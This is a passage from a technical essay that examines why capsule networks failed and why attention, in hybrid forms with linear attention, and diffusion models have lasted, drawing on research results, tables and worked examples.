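A nose could belong to any of several faces, so the network has to decide which higher capsule, or parent, should receive the output of each lower one. The 2017 procedure, routing by agreement, works like this:

1. Each lower capsule *i* multiplies its output *u*ᵢ by a learned matrix to produce a vote for each parent *j*: *p*ᵢⱼ = *W*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ.
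2. A softmax turns routing scores *b*ᵢⱼ, which start at zero, into couplings: *c*ᵢⱼ = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢₖ). The couplings from one lower capsule add up to 1, so at first every parent gets an equal share.
3. Each parent takes the weighted sum of its votes: *s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ.
4. A squashing function shortens this sum to a length below 1 and keeps its direction. The result is the parent's output, *v*ⱼ.
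5. The dot product of vote and output, which is large when they point the same way, raises the routing score: *b*ᵢⱼ ← *b*ᵢⱼ + *p*ᵢⱼ · *v*ⱼ. The procedure then returns to step 2.

Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds. Training fixes the matrices, but the network works out the couplings afresh for every image.

The original capsule networks used a squashing function that multiplied the direction of a capsule's input vector *s*, of length ‖*s*‖, by ‖*s*‖² / (1 + ‖*s*‖²). In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) used the factor 1 − exp(−‖*s*‖) instead because it responds better to short vectors. The original function shrinks a vector of length 0.1 to about 0.01, while the replacement shrinks it to about 0.095, a large difference when several layers are stacked.

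Here is one round of routing with the newer squashing function, three lower capsules and two possible parents, A and B. All couplings start at 0.50. The weighted sum for A is (1, 0.5), which has length 1.12, and the function shrinks it to (0.60, 0.30). For B, the first two votes cancel, leaving a weighted sum of (0, 0.5), which the function shrinks to (0, 0.39).

| Lower capsule | Vote for A | Vote for B | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | New coupling to A |
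|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Capsule 1's new coupling to A is exp(0.60) / (exp(0.60) + exp(0)), or about 0.65. Capsules 1 and 2 make similar predictions for A, so both now send more of their output there. Capsule 3's prediction differs from theirs, so its output shifts slightly towards B. The new couplings raise the length of A's output from 0.67 to 0.75.

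A second round moves the couplings to about 0.79, 0.79 and 0.44. With unlimited rounds, they would approach 1, 1 and 0, because nothing in the procedure keeps them from these extremes.

### The boom

The first results were promising. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional baseline. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, its error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1%. The most striking result was on AffNIST, which contains slightly rotated, sheared, stretched or shifted digits. Neither network had trained on any of these distortions except shifts, and the capsule network classified 79% of the digits correctly, against 66% for the baseline.

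Capsule networks did less well on colour photographs. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tries to account for everything in the image. They thought the approach was fundamentally better but would need "a lot more small insights" to overtake a mature technology.

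Many later variants changed the routing. Hinton's group replaced the vector with a pose matrix and a separate activation, and used expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for finding clusters, to look for agreement among the votes. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) lists other variants based on kernel density estimation and variational Bayes, and hybrids of capsules with group convolutions or generative adversarial networks. Applications included lung cancer screening, video analysis and detecting faults in bearings. According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, the yearly number of capsule papers grew rapidly and then stagnated somewhat, though the number at the leading conferences was still rising by 2022.

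Capsule networks did not get larger as more papers were published about them. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the usual test of whether a vision method worked at a realistic scale. In 2023, Mitterreiter and colleagues reported that the best capsule network reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.02% for the best convolutional network and 90.88% for the best Transformer-based model.

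The gap between 60.07% and 90% exaggerates the weakness of capsules. *STAR-CAPS* (2019) reports 60.07% for a fairly small network, while the models at 90% came two or three years later, from groups trying to set the record. A fairer comparison is Inception V3, a convolutional network from before the capsule boom, which scored 78.8%, still almost 19 points higher. The STAR-CAPS network had also replaced iterative routing with a form of attention, because routing took too much computation, and nobody had shown that the original capsule design worked on ImageNet.

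### A flawed implementation

One explanation is that the idea was sound but the 2017 network failed to implement it. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested this with 121 architectures that had one to eight routing layers, training 81 on AffNIST and 40 on CIFAR10. If capsules worked as intended, each image would produce its own tree of parts and wholes, and the tree would stay the same when the viewpoint changed.

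They found neither. In a network with four routing layers, they measured how much the parent each capsule was routed to varied from image to image. In the two middle layers, a capsule had in effect fewer than two possible parents, so its route was nearly fixed. The lengths of the capsule vectors also changed when they rotated or stretched an image, although length should depend only on whether a part is present.

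Many capsules also went "dead", meaning that their outputs were close to zero for every image. In the fourth capsule layer of the same network, 63% were dead, and in a deeper network, one layer had 29 dead capsules out of 32. The cause is a vanishing gradient. Training adjusts a capsule's matrix by an amount proportional to the capsule's output, and the signal that could increase the output is proportional to the matrix, so once both are small, neither can recover. The last layer avoids this problem because the training loss acts on it directly.

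*Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* had already reported vanishing gradients in stacked capsule layers in 2019, and its proposed remedy was a different routing rule. The results from 2023 show how much depth cost the standard design. These are the best accuracies at each depth:

| Routing layers | AffNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 86% | 77% |
| 4 | 85% | 69% |
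| 5 | 84% | 49% |
| 6 | 83% | 43% |

Adding layers is one of the main ways to use more compute in a vision network, but here it made the capsule network worse. This is a serious failure because the purpose of capsules was to build objects from parts over several levels.

Mitterreiter and colleagues studied the original routing and expect similar trouble in other softmax-based versions, but they did not test them all, so their findings may not apply to every capsule network. DeepCaps, a deeper design that borrows skip connections from convolutional networks, reached 91.52% accuracy on CIFAR10, according to *RobCaps* (2023), and handled distorted images much better than a shallow capsule network. Better engineering could therefore fix some of the problems, but it is unclear whether the capsule mechanism was worth having.

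### Routing that added nothing

In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) tested what routing contributes by comparing five routing algorithms with two trivial substitutes: fixed, equal couplings and random couplings. They used a capsule layer on top of ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10.

| Algorithm | Equal couplings | Random couplings | Best with routing | Ten rounds of routing |
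|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet (the 2017 original) | 90.86% | 91.09% | 88.93% | 86.49% |
| EMCaps | 93.03% | 93.17% | 92.76% | 92.35% |
| OptimCaps | 93.39% | 93.31% | 93.16% | 92.32% |
| GroupCaps | 91.36% | 91.27% | 91.51% | 90.29% |
| AttnCaps | 93.20% | 93.08% | 83.16% | 42.57% |

Only GroupCaps gained anything from routing, and its gain was far smaller than the variation between runs. AttnCaps did worst, but its inventors had designed it for answering questions about images, so its collapse may be weak evidence about capsules in general. More rounds of routing usually made results worse, as the couplings moved towards 0 or 1, which the worked example suggests they would. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the original procedure converges, but Paik and colleagues' objection was to the result it reached.

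They also trained networks with routing and then tested them without it, which did no serious harm and often helped slightly. When they broke up the capsules and regrouped the neurons arbitrarily, the network learned just as well. This should have hurt if each capsule's neurons jointly described a part and its pose. Using a feature extractor with only two layers instead of ResNet-34 did not improve the results, which is evidence against the objection that ResNet-34 had left the capsules little to do.

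Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, removed routing from the original network and tested it on four data sets. Accuracy went up slightly on all four, for example from 74.64% to 76.28% on CIFAR10. They also explained why so little was lost. A parent's input is

*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*W*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ = Σᵢ *W*′ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ, where *W*′ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢⱼ*W*ᵢⱼ,

so training can absorb the couplings into the matrices. Strictly, this works only if the couplings are the same for every image, and routing exists to make them differ. But Mitterreiter and colleagues later found that they hardly did. A network with nearly fixed routes has little use for a procedure that recalculates them.

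Even in the founding paper, routing seemed to add little on MNIST. A single round amounts to no routing, because the couplings keep their equal starting values. Three rounds cut the error from 0.29% to 0.25%, a difference of four images out of 10,000. They were no better than one round unless the network was also trained to redraw the digit. Routing did seem to help with overlapping digits, where the error fell from 7.5% to 5.2%. But when Gu and Tresp repeated that task, they got 95% accuracy with routing and 95.49% without.

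Mitterreiter and colleagues write that equal couplings gave better accuracy than routing, and on AffNIST this holds for all 21 of the best models they list. On CIFAR10, however, routing was ahead in 19 of 21 models and level in the other two. Most of the leads were three points or less, and the comparison favoured routing because it used the models that had done best with routing. But in three of the deeper models, equal couplings scored only 13% to 21%, close to guessing, while routing scored 66% to 76%. These low scores look like failed training runs, but it is possible that routing sometimes helps a deep capsule network to train.

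### The baseline was weak

Even without routing, a capsule network might have had an advantage because it used vectors and matrices. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) analyzed the components of the 2017 design and traced most of its success on AffNIST to something simpler. They stopped training each model they compared at about 99.22% accuracy on undistorted digits, so that the models differed only in robustness.

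| Model | Parameters | AffNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline of 2017 | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Capsule network of 2017 | 13.5 million | 79% |
| The same without routing | 13.5 million | 81.81% |
| Shared matrices, with routing | 7.5 million | 89.03% |
| Shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 million | 93.21% |
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.11% |

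The largest gain comes from sharing matrices. In the original network, each lower capsule had its own set, so a matrix was trained only on the parts that appeared at its position. If a distorted digit put a different part there, the vote carried little information. Using the same matrices at every position solved this. It also made the capsule layer do almost the same thing as global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image and was already common in convolutional networks. The 2017 baseline lacked this pooling, and when Gu and colleagues added it to an otherwise plain network, the result was at least as robust as the best capsule network, with fewer parameters.

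Filter size also contributed to the capsule network's lead on AffNIST. The 2017 capsule network used nine-by-nine filters, while the convolutional network it was compared with used five-by-five. When both used five-by-five filters, the lead shrank from 13 points to about 4. With three-by-three filters, the convolutional network was ahead.

Some capsule components did help. Removing the squashing function from the version with shared matrices cut its AffNIST accuracy from 93.55% to 80.42%. Capsules also have one good result outside these experiments. Ahmed and Torresani tested networks on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, using camera angles absent from training. A capsule network with expectation-maximisation routing got 86.5% right and their own version got 86.3%, both with about 320,000 parameters, while a convolutional network with 4.2 million got 80.0%. That baseline may have been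 weak as well, but Gu and colleagues tested only digits, so their experiments don't show whether it was.

### Slow on the wrong hardware

The other common explanation is that capsule networks were never fairly tested because they ran badly on the available machines. Barham and Isard met this problem in their own capsule research, which they discuss in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the operations and a sixteenth of the parameters of their convolutional network. It still ran much slower in both main software frameworks, and it ran out of memory at much smaller model sizes.

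Graphics processors and other AI accelerators are fastest at a few standard operations, especially large matrix multiplications, for which engineers have written highly tuned code. Capsule votes don't fit that code. Barham and Isard could run them reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but the best method they found for accelerators was to rearrange the data to suit the standard operations, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than the calculation required. Tools that generate new code automatically didn't solve the problem either. Barham and Isard tested one on an ordinary convolution, and after an hour's search its code was still eight times slower than it should have been.

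Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses capsules as one example of how hardware affects which ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Most of its components existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the matrix multiplications it needs, and it took off only after researchers began using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Hardware can also make a successful method harder to replace. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises this concern about chips tuned for Transformers, whose attention suits parallel hardware well.

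Hooker concedes that one can rarely know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. For capsules, though, small experiments provide some evidence. Equal couplings beat learned routes in networks that researchers did manage to train, and slow chips can't explain that result because they only limit how many networks researchers can train and how large those networks can be.

The design also accounted for some of the memory and computation that capsule networks needed. The original network has a separate matrix for every pair of lower capsule and class. For MNIST, with 1,152 capsules, 10 classes and 128 numbers per matrix, that is about 1.5 million parameters. At ImageNet's usual image size and with 1,000 classes, the same layer would need about 44 billion. Routing also takes more operations than self-attention, whatever hardware it runs on. By the formulas that Mitterreiter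 and colleagues give, connecting 1,000 capsules of 16 numbers each to 1,000 parents takes on the order of 256 million operations, while self-attention on vectors of the same size takes about 16 million.

Engineers have since designed hardware for capsules. *FastCaps* (2025) describes a design for a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire, and *CapsBeam* (2025) does the same for a capsule network that forms ultrasound images. Both prune the network and simplify the routing before putting it on the chip, so even these purpose-built accelerators do not run the original network at full size. New architectures still appear, such as *MSPCaps* (2025), which has a new routing method. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) reviews what capsules have achieved and cites better accuracy on CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing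 pictures, which are still the field's benchmarks after nine years.

The evidence best supports the explanation that routing added little or nothing. Three groups tested this by removing routing, and only the CIFAR10 results from 2023 clearly favour keeping it. The design faults are largely part of the same explanation, since nearly fixed routes explain why equal couplings do as well, and dead capsules explain why depth didn't help. Poor hardware support made these problems harder to discover and fix, and may have kept researchers from developing a better variant, but it did not cause the failures at small scale.

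### A case of the bitter lesson?

Capsule networks build in the kind of knowledge that Sutton warns against. They assume that objects consist of parts, that each part has a pose and belongs to one whole, and that matrices relate the poses. Their failure is consistent with his advice.

The strong reading predicts that a method like this will take an early lead and lose it as compute grows, but capsule networks didn't fail that way. Their early lead on AffNIST came from a weak baseline. A plain convolutional network with average pooling matched the best capsule network on 40-by-40-pixel images, so there was no real lead to lose. Their one remaining success, on unfamiliar views of toys, could be such an early lead, but these studies vary depth, routing and data sets, and none compares scaling laws fitted to capsule and convolutional networks.

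The AffNIST comparison also complicates the idea that human knowledge was the problem. Both kinds of network were robust because they treated every position in the image alike, which is also built-in knowledge about space. Capsules lost there to a simpler assumption of the same kind, which some vision networks had already adopted before 2017.

The weak reading fits capsule networks better. A comparison with the best simpler rival, run on a single graphics card, would have counted against capsules as early as 2017. But that comparison needed no information about scaling, so capsules are poor evidence that scaling separates methods that last from methods that fade, and better evidence for checking the baseline first.

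## Why did attention last, and in what form?

The Transformer and the capsule network both use dot products and a softmax to set weights, but attention does this once per layer instead of over several rounds. Nine years after the Transformer was introduced, leading language models still contain attention layers, so attention meets the five-year standard for endurance. But many of these models now use ordinary attention in only a quarter of their layers, so it is less clear what has lasted.

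### Queries, keys and values

Before the Transformer, translation systems used attention to help recurrent networks, which tended to lose information about early words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent network and kept attention.

In *self-attention*, the tokens of a text draw information from one another. A layer starts with one vector per token and works like this:

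1. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the position holds, and the value is the information itself.
2. It takes the dot product of a token's query with every token's key. A large result means a good match.
3. It divides these scores by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key.
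4. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The token's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole calculation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*.

Suppose keys have four numbers and a query's dot products with three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first token would get a weight of 0.87. Longer vectors tend to make the undivided weights even more uneven, because their dot products vary more. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the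 softmax to an extreme where it passes almost no learning signal.

A language model also needs a mask, which stops each token from drawing on later ones. Without the mask, the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

### Parallel training and its price

A classical recurrent network computes its memory at position *t* from its memory at position *t* − 1. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it therefore has to process the text one step at a time, and training then has to go back through the same steps. Extra processors can work on other texts, but they can't reduce the number of sequential steps each text requires.

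Self-attention has no such chain. Within a layer, no token's output depends on another token's output. During training the whole text is already known, so a chip can process every position at once. (A Transformer that writes text must still produce one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input.) Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a text of *n* tokens with vectors of length *d*, ignoring constant factors:

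| Layer | Operations | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | *n*² · *d* | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | *n* · *d*² | *n* | *n* |

The short path matters because a network learns a connection between distant words more easily when the signal passes through fewer steps. The table also shows that a self-attention layer needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer whenever *n* is smaller than *d*. In 2017 *n* was usually smaller, because the task was translating single sentences and the base model's vectors had 512 numbers.

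On English-to-German translation, the larger Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about the same training compute, 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. A smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute, after training for 12 hours on eight chips. Later scaling curves showed that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, grew with compute.

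Full attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with *n*², and doubling the text quadruples it. In *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family that combines full attention with linear attention, a substitute that needs less computation. The table gives the work done at each length, relative to the same method at 512 tokens, and the memory that one layer needs for the earlier text.

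| Tokens | Full attention: work | Full attention: memory | Linear attention: work | Linear attention: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 1 MiB | 1 | 1 MiB |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 MiB | 2 | 1 MiB |
| 2,048 | 16 | 4 MiB | 4 | 1 MiB |
| 4,096 | 64 | 8 MiB | 8 | 1 MiB |

Full attention needs more memory as the text gets longer because the model stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a *cache*, which it reads again for each token it generates. This was a minor computational burden when translating sentences, but it is a major one when a model works through a whole code repository.

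### The general part and the design choices

Attention assumes little about its input. Without a mask or positional information, shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, so attention is equivariant to reordering, as convolution is to shifts. Convolution also assumes that neighbours belong together, whereas an attention layer learns which tokens are relevant to which.

Much of the rest of the design was a matter of choice. Word order matters in language, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to mark each position. A learned pattern gave nearly identical results, and most developers have since switched to rotary encoding. The original design ran eight attention calculations, or *heads*, side by side in each layer. Even the dot product had an alternative, additive attention, which scores each match with a small neural network. In a small example of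 the hardware lottery, Vaswani and colleagues preferred the dot product because existing matrix multiplication code made it much faster.

Developers have changed many of these details to save memory or time. *Grouped-query attention* lets several heads share keys and values. *Latent attention* stores a compressed version of them. *Sparse attention* reads only selected earlier tokens. All three keep the ability to look up particular earlier tokens by their content, which linear attention gives up.

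### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention replaces the softmax score with a product *φ*(*q*) · *φ*(*k*), where *φ* is some function applied to the query and the key separately. Leaving aside the division that makes the weights add up to 1, the output for token *i* is

Σⱼ (*φ*(*q*ᵢ) · *φ*(*k*ⱼ)) *v*ⱼ = *φ*(*q*ᵢ)ᵀ *S*ᵢ, where *S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *φ*(*k*ⱼ) *v*ⱼᵀ,

and *j* runs over the tokens up to *i*. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum. What remains, *S*ᵢ, is a matrix that the model updates by adding one term per token: *S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *φ*(*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢᵀ. The model can then throw the individual keys and values away. The softmax rules out this shortcut because its exponential locks each query and key together.

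Linear attention is therefore a recurrent network. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives the size of its memory, or *state*, as *d*² + *d* numbers per head. The extra *d* numbers are for the division left out above. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), it has 69 linear-attention layers with 96 heads each, and each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers. Together, these states hold about 109 million numbers, regardless of the text's length.

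Linear attention trains faster than older recurrent networks because its updates are linear and can be grouped. Zhang and colleagues describe how software splits the text into chunks, does most of the computation for all chunks in parallel, and works sequentially only when passing the state from one chunk to the next. Recurrence returned to large models in a form that keeps most of the Transformer's parallel training, which suggests that parallel training was a large part of why attention had replaced recurrence.

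The simple version of linear attention only adds to its state, so old information accumulates alongside new. Performer, an early linear attention, scaled badly in Google's 2022 comparison. Newer designs also erase old information. For example, Gated DeltaNet, which recent Qwen models use, shrinks the old state a little at every token and removes part of what it stored under the current key before writing the new value.

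A state of fixed size can't hold every detail of an ever longer text, however well a model manages it. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested how much this matters with 72 models, which combined six kinds of linear attention with full attention in five proportions. The proportion had little effect on how well the models predicted text, but having more full-attention layers greatly improved recall, the ability to retrieve a particular item from earlier in the text. The paper recommends between three and six linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer.

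### What leading models use now

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) records the attention designs of 59 model releases from 14 families, up to September 22, 2026, and classifies all but one. *Hybrid* models, which mix different kinds of attention or memory, became much more common.

| Period | Releases classified | Hybrid | Hybrid with recurrent layers |
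|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36%) | 6 (24%) |
| 2026, to September | 27 | 17 (63%) | 9 (33%) |

The last column, a count from the survey's inventory, shows a slower change than the headline figures. Eleven of the 26 hybrids have no recurrent layers and instead mix attention over the whole text with attention over a recent window or selected tokens. Six of the nine recurrent hybrids in 2026 are Qwen models, so the trend depends heavily on one developer.

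Tan and colleagues also compared eleven leading models with downloadable weights, all of which can still retrieve individual earlier tokens. Five combine this ability with recurrent layers. Kimi K3, for instance, repeats a pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one latent-attention layer. Among the six that use no recurrence, MiniMax-M3 has 3 layers of full attention and 57 of sparse attention, and K2-Horizon uses full grouped-query attention throughout.

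Some developers have tried linear attention and then dropped it. The Chinese company MiniMax released models in 2025 with seven linear attention layers for each softmax layer. It returned to full attention in every layer with MiniMax-M2, then adopted sparse layers in M3. The survey does not show whether quality, cost or software caused the change.

Tan and colleagues chose their releases by hand and included only publicly documented designs. Claude, GPT and Gemini are missing, so the survey can't show which designs the strongest models use. It also can't show that a design made a model good, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

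### Olmo Hybrid: a controlled comparison

A controlled comparison requires training models that differ only in their layers. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, came close to this at a fairly large scale. They started from Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter Transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. In three quarters of its layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept the others, and trained the resulting model on up to 6 trillion tokens.

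The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. After the first stage of training, the hybrid was behind on code and general question answering, but after a second stage on selected data it led in every area of the main test suite.

Merrill and colleagues also trained a Transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data for each size. The data and training settings were the same throughout. They fitted this formula, which separates the number of parameters *N* from the number of training tokens *D*:

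*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* · *N*^(−*α*) + *B* · *D*^(−*β*)

*E* is the irreducible loss. *A* and *B* are scaling coefficients, and *α* and *β* are scaling exponents. The table gives the fitted exponents, the error on an easy set of benchmarks at the largest size (lower is better), and the projected reduction in training tokens compared with a Transformer of the same size.

| Model | *α* | *β* | Benchmark error at 1B | Token saving at 1B | Token saving at 70B |
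|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.682 | 1× | 1× |
| Purely recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.677 | 0.82× | about 1.7× |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.669 | about 1.3× | about 1.9× |

The differences between the exponents are within statistical error. When Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22 for all three models, the data coefficient *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% confidence interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the Transformer (88.7 to 102.0). If everything else is equal, this 12% difference means the Transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss.

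This gain is in the coefficient alone, so it should not change with scale. The projected rise from 1.3 to 1.9 times comes from the looser fit, and the data can't confirm the differences that fit shows between models. At 10^22 FLOP, the projected losses are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the Transformer, but the interval for the difference includes zero. However, the fitted curve predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter hybrid to within 0.28%, which is good evidence that the curve holds well beyond the models used to fit it.

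*Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports separate scaling curves in which hybrids also consistently outperformed pure softmax attention. Its hybrids did well at high compute with seven linear layers for each softmax layer, while Merrill and colleagues got their best results at their largest model sizes with a ratio of three to one. Including both kinds of layer seems to matter more than the exact ratio.

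The benefit of attention shows up in retrieval tests rather than on the easy benchmarks, where the purely recurrent model beat the Transformer at all seven sizes. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks in long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 92.7 at 4,000 tokens and 85.0 at 64,000. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model of about the same size, scored 68.2 and 0.0. Falcon Mamba is an older design and was trained on different data, so not all of the gap comes from the missing attention, but a drop to zero is what one would expect of a memory that has run out of room.

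### Does expressive power explain the gain?

Merrill and colleagues argue that the hybrid learns faster because it can represent more kinds of computation. One example is a shell game in code: a program repeatedly swaps the values of five variables, then asks for one of them. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers and, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, cannot follow an unlimited number of swaps. A recurrent model can apply each swap as it arrives. With *k* = (1, −1)/√2, for example, the update matrix

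*I* − 2*kk*ᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

exchanges two stored entries. Standard Gated DeltaNet can only go as far as *I* − *kk*ᵀ, which averages them. Merrill and colleagues therefore added the factor of 2, which gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue.

Attention, by contrast, can look up one entry in a long list, which a recurrent model can't do reliably once the list outgrows its state. A hybrid can track the swaps and look up entries, and it can combine these by using the result of the tracking as the position to look up. In experiments with small models, only the hybrid stayed almost perfect as the combined task got harder.

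To connect this with scaling, Merrill and colleagues treat language as a very large number of separate tasks, some common and most rare, whose frequencies follow a power law. An architecture can express most of these tasks but not a fraction *ε*. It learns an expressible task after *T* relevant examples. It can only approximate the others by memorising cases, which takes a larger number, *T*′. If it eventually does equally well on both kinds, the data coefficient is proportional to

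(1 − *ε*) · *T*^*s* + *ε* · *T*′^*s*,

where the exponent *s* depends only on how common the tasks are. A more expressive architecture has a smaller *ε*, so its coefficient falls and its exponent stays the same. This is the pattern in the measured curves.

Merrill and colleagues' own ablation counts against this explanation, however, so the saving in tokens is much better established than the reason for it. Hybrids without the factor of 2 did about as well on the benchmarks at 1 billion parameters (0.667 against 0.669), although they failed the hardest version of the combined task almost half the time. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) shows that the eigenvalues of Kimi K3's kind of linear attention lie between 0 and 1, so Kimi K3 also does without the factor. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may help in some other way,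 perhaps by making training more stable.

### Is attention being displaced?

Attention first became dominant because it made good use of training compute. It no longer has that advantage over the best recurrent layers, which also train in parallel and reach a similar or lower loss. It is still better at retrieval, and this matters more as texts get longer, because its cache grows with the text and a recurrent state doesn't. The growing cache also takes more memory and compute. Hybrids are a sensible response because they use a few attention layers for retrieval and layers that need less memory and compute for the rest.

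Hybrids have few full-attention layers (16 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B), but Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, found that these layers take up most of the time needed to generate each token after a long text. They limited these layers to reading the first 256 tokens, a recent window and the blocks most relevant to the current query. A small Qwen model then ran 2.2 times faster at 256,000 tokens, with about the same accuracy on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. But reducing what attention is able to read is harder than reducing how much it reads, because any earlier token might become relevant later, so they kept the whole cache in memory.

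Attention may have lasted partly because it had better tools. At 4,096 tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear-attention layer needed 8.7 times fewer operations than full attention but ran three times slower on a Huawei chip for small devices. Rewritten software made the linear-attention code up to 36 times faster, so much of the slowdown was fixable. A software setting that Olmo Hybrid needed for stable results similarly cut its text generation speed to between 0.5 and 0.9 times that of Olmo 3. After further training with a recipe developed for Olmo 3, Olmo Hybrid also scored only 10.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 20.4 for the Olmo 3 Transformer. As tools and recipes improve, recurrent layers may well make up more of the network.

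The evidence so far suggests that attention has lasted and is not on its way out. Models such as K2-Horizon still use it throughout, and hybrids use it as a component. The weak reading of the bitter lesson predicts that hybrids will last too, because their advantage seems to hold as compute grows. It gives no reason to expect attention to disappear unless a purely recurrent model learns to retrieve information as well as models with attention do. The strong reading gives little basis for predicting whether attention or recurrence will win, because neither kind of layer contains much human knowledge about language.

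The outcome of a bet between the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush could depend on how one counts hybrids. They have wagered on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027, but the proposition does not specify whether a hybrid of attention and recurrence would count. A commenter raised this question on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that copies the wager.

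## Why did diffusion models last?

Diffusion is a way of training a model to generate things, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015, but it became popular after *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that it could produce good images. Until then, the best image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Six years after the 2020 paper, diffusion models and their close relatives are among the main ways of generating images and video, so they meet the standard for endurance.

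### Adding noise and removing it

Ho and colleagues added Gaussian noise to an image over 1,000 steps. The variance of the noise added at step *t*, written *β*ₜ, rose evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is also Gaussian, one formula gives the noisy image at any step:

*x*ₜ = √*ᾱ*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) · *ε*

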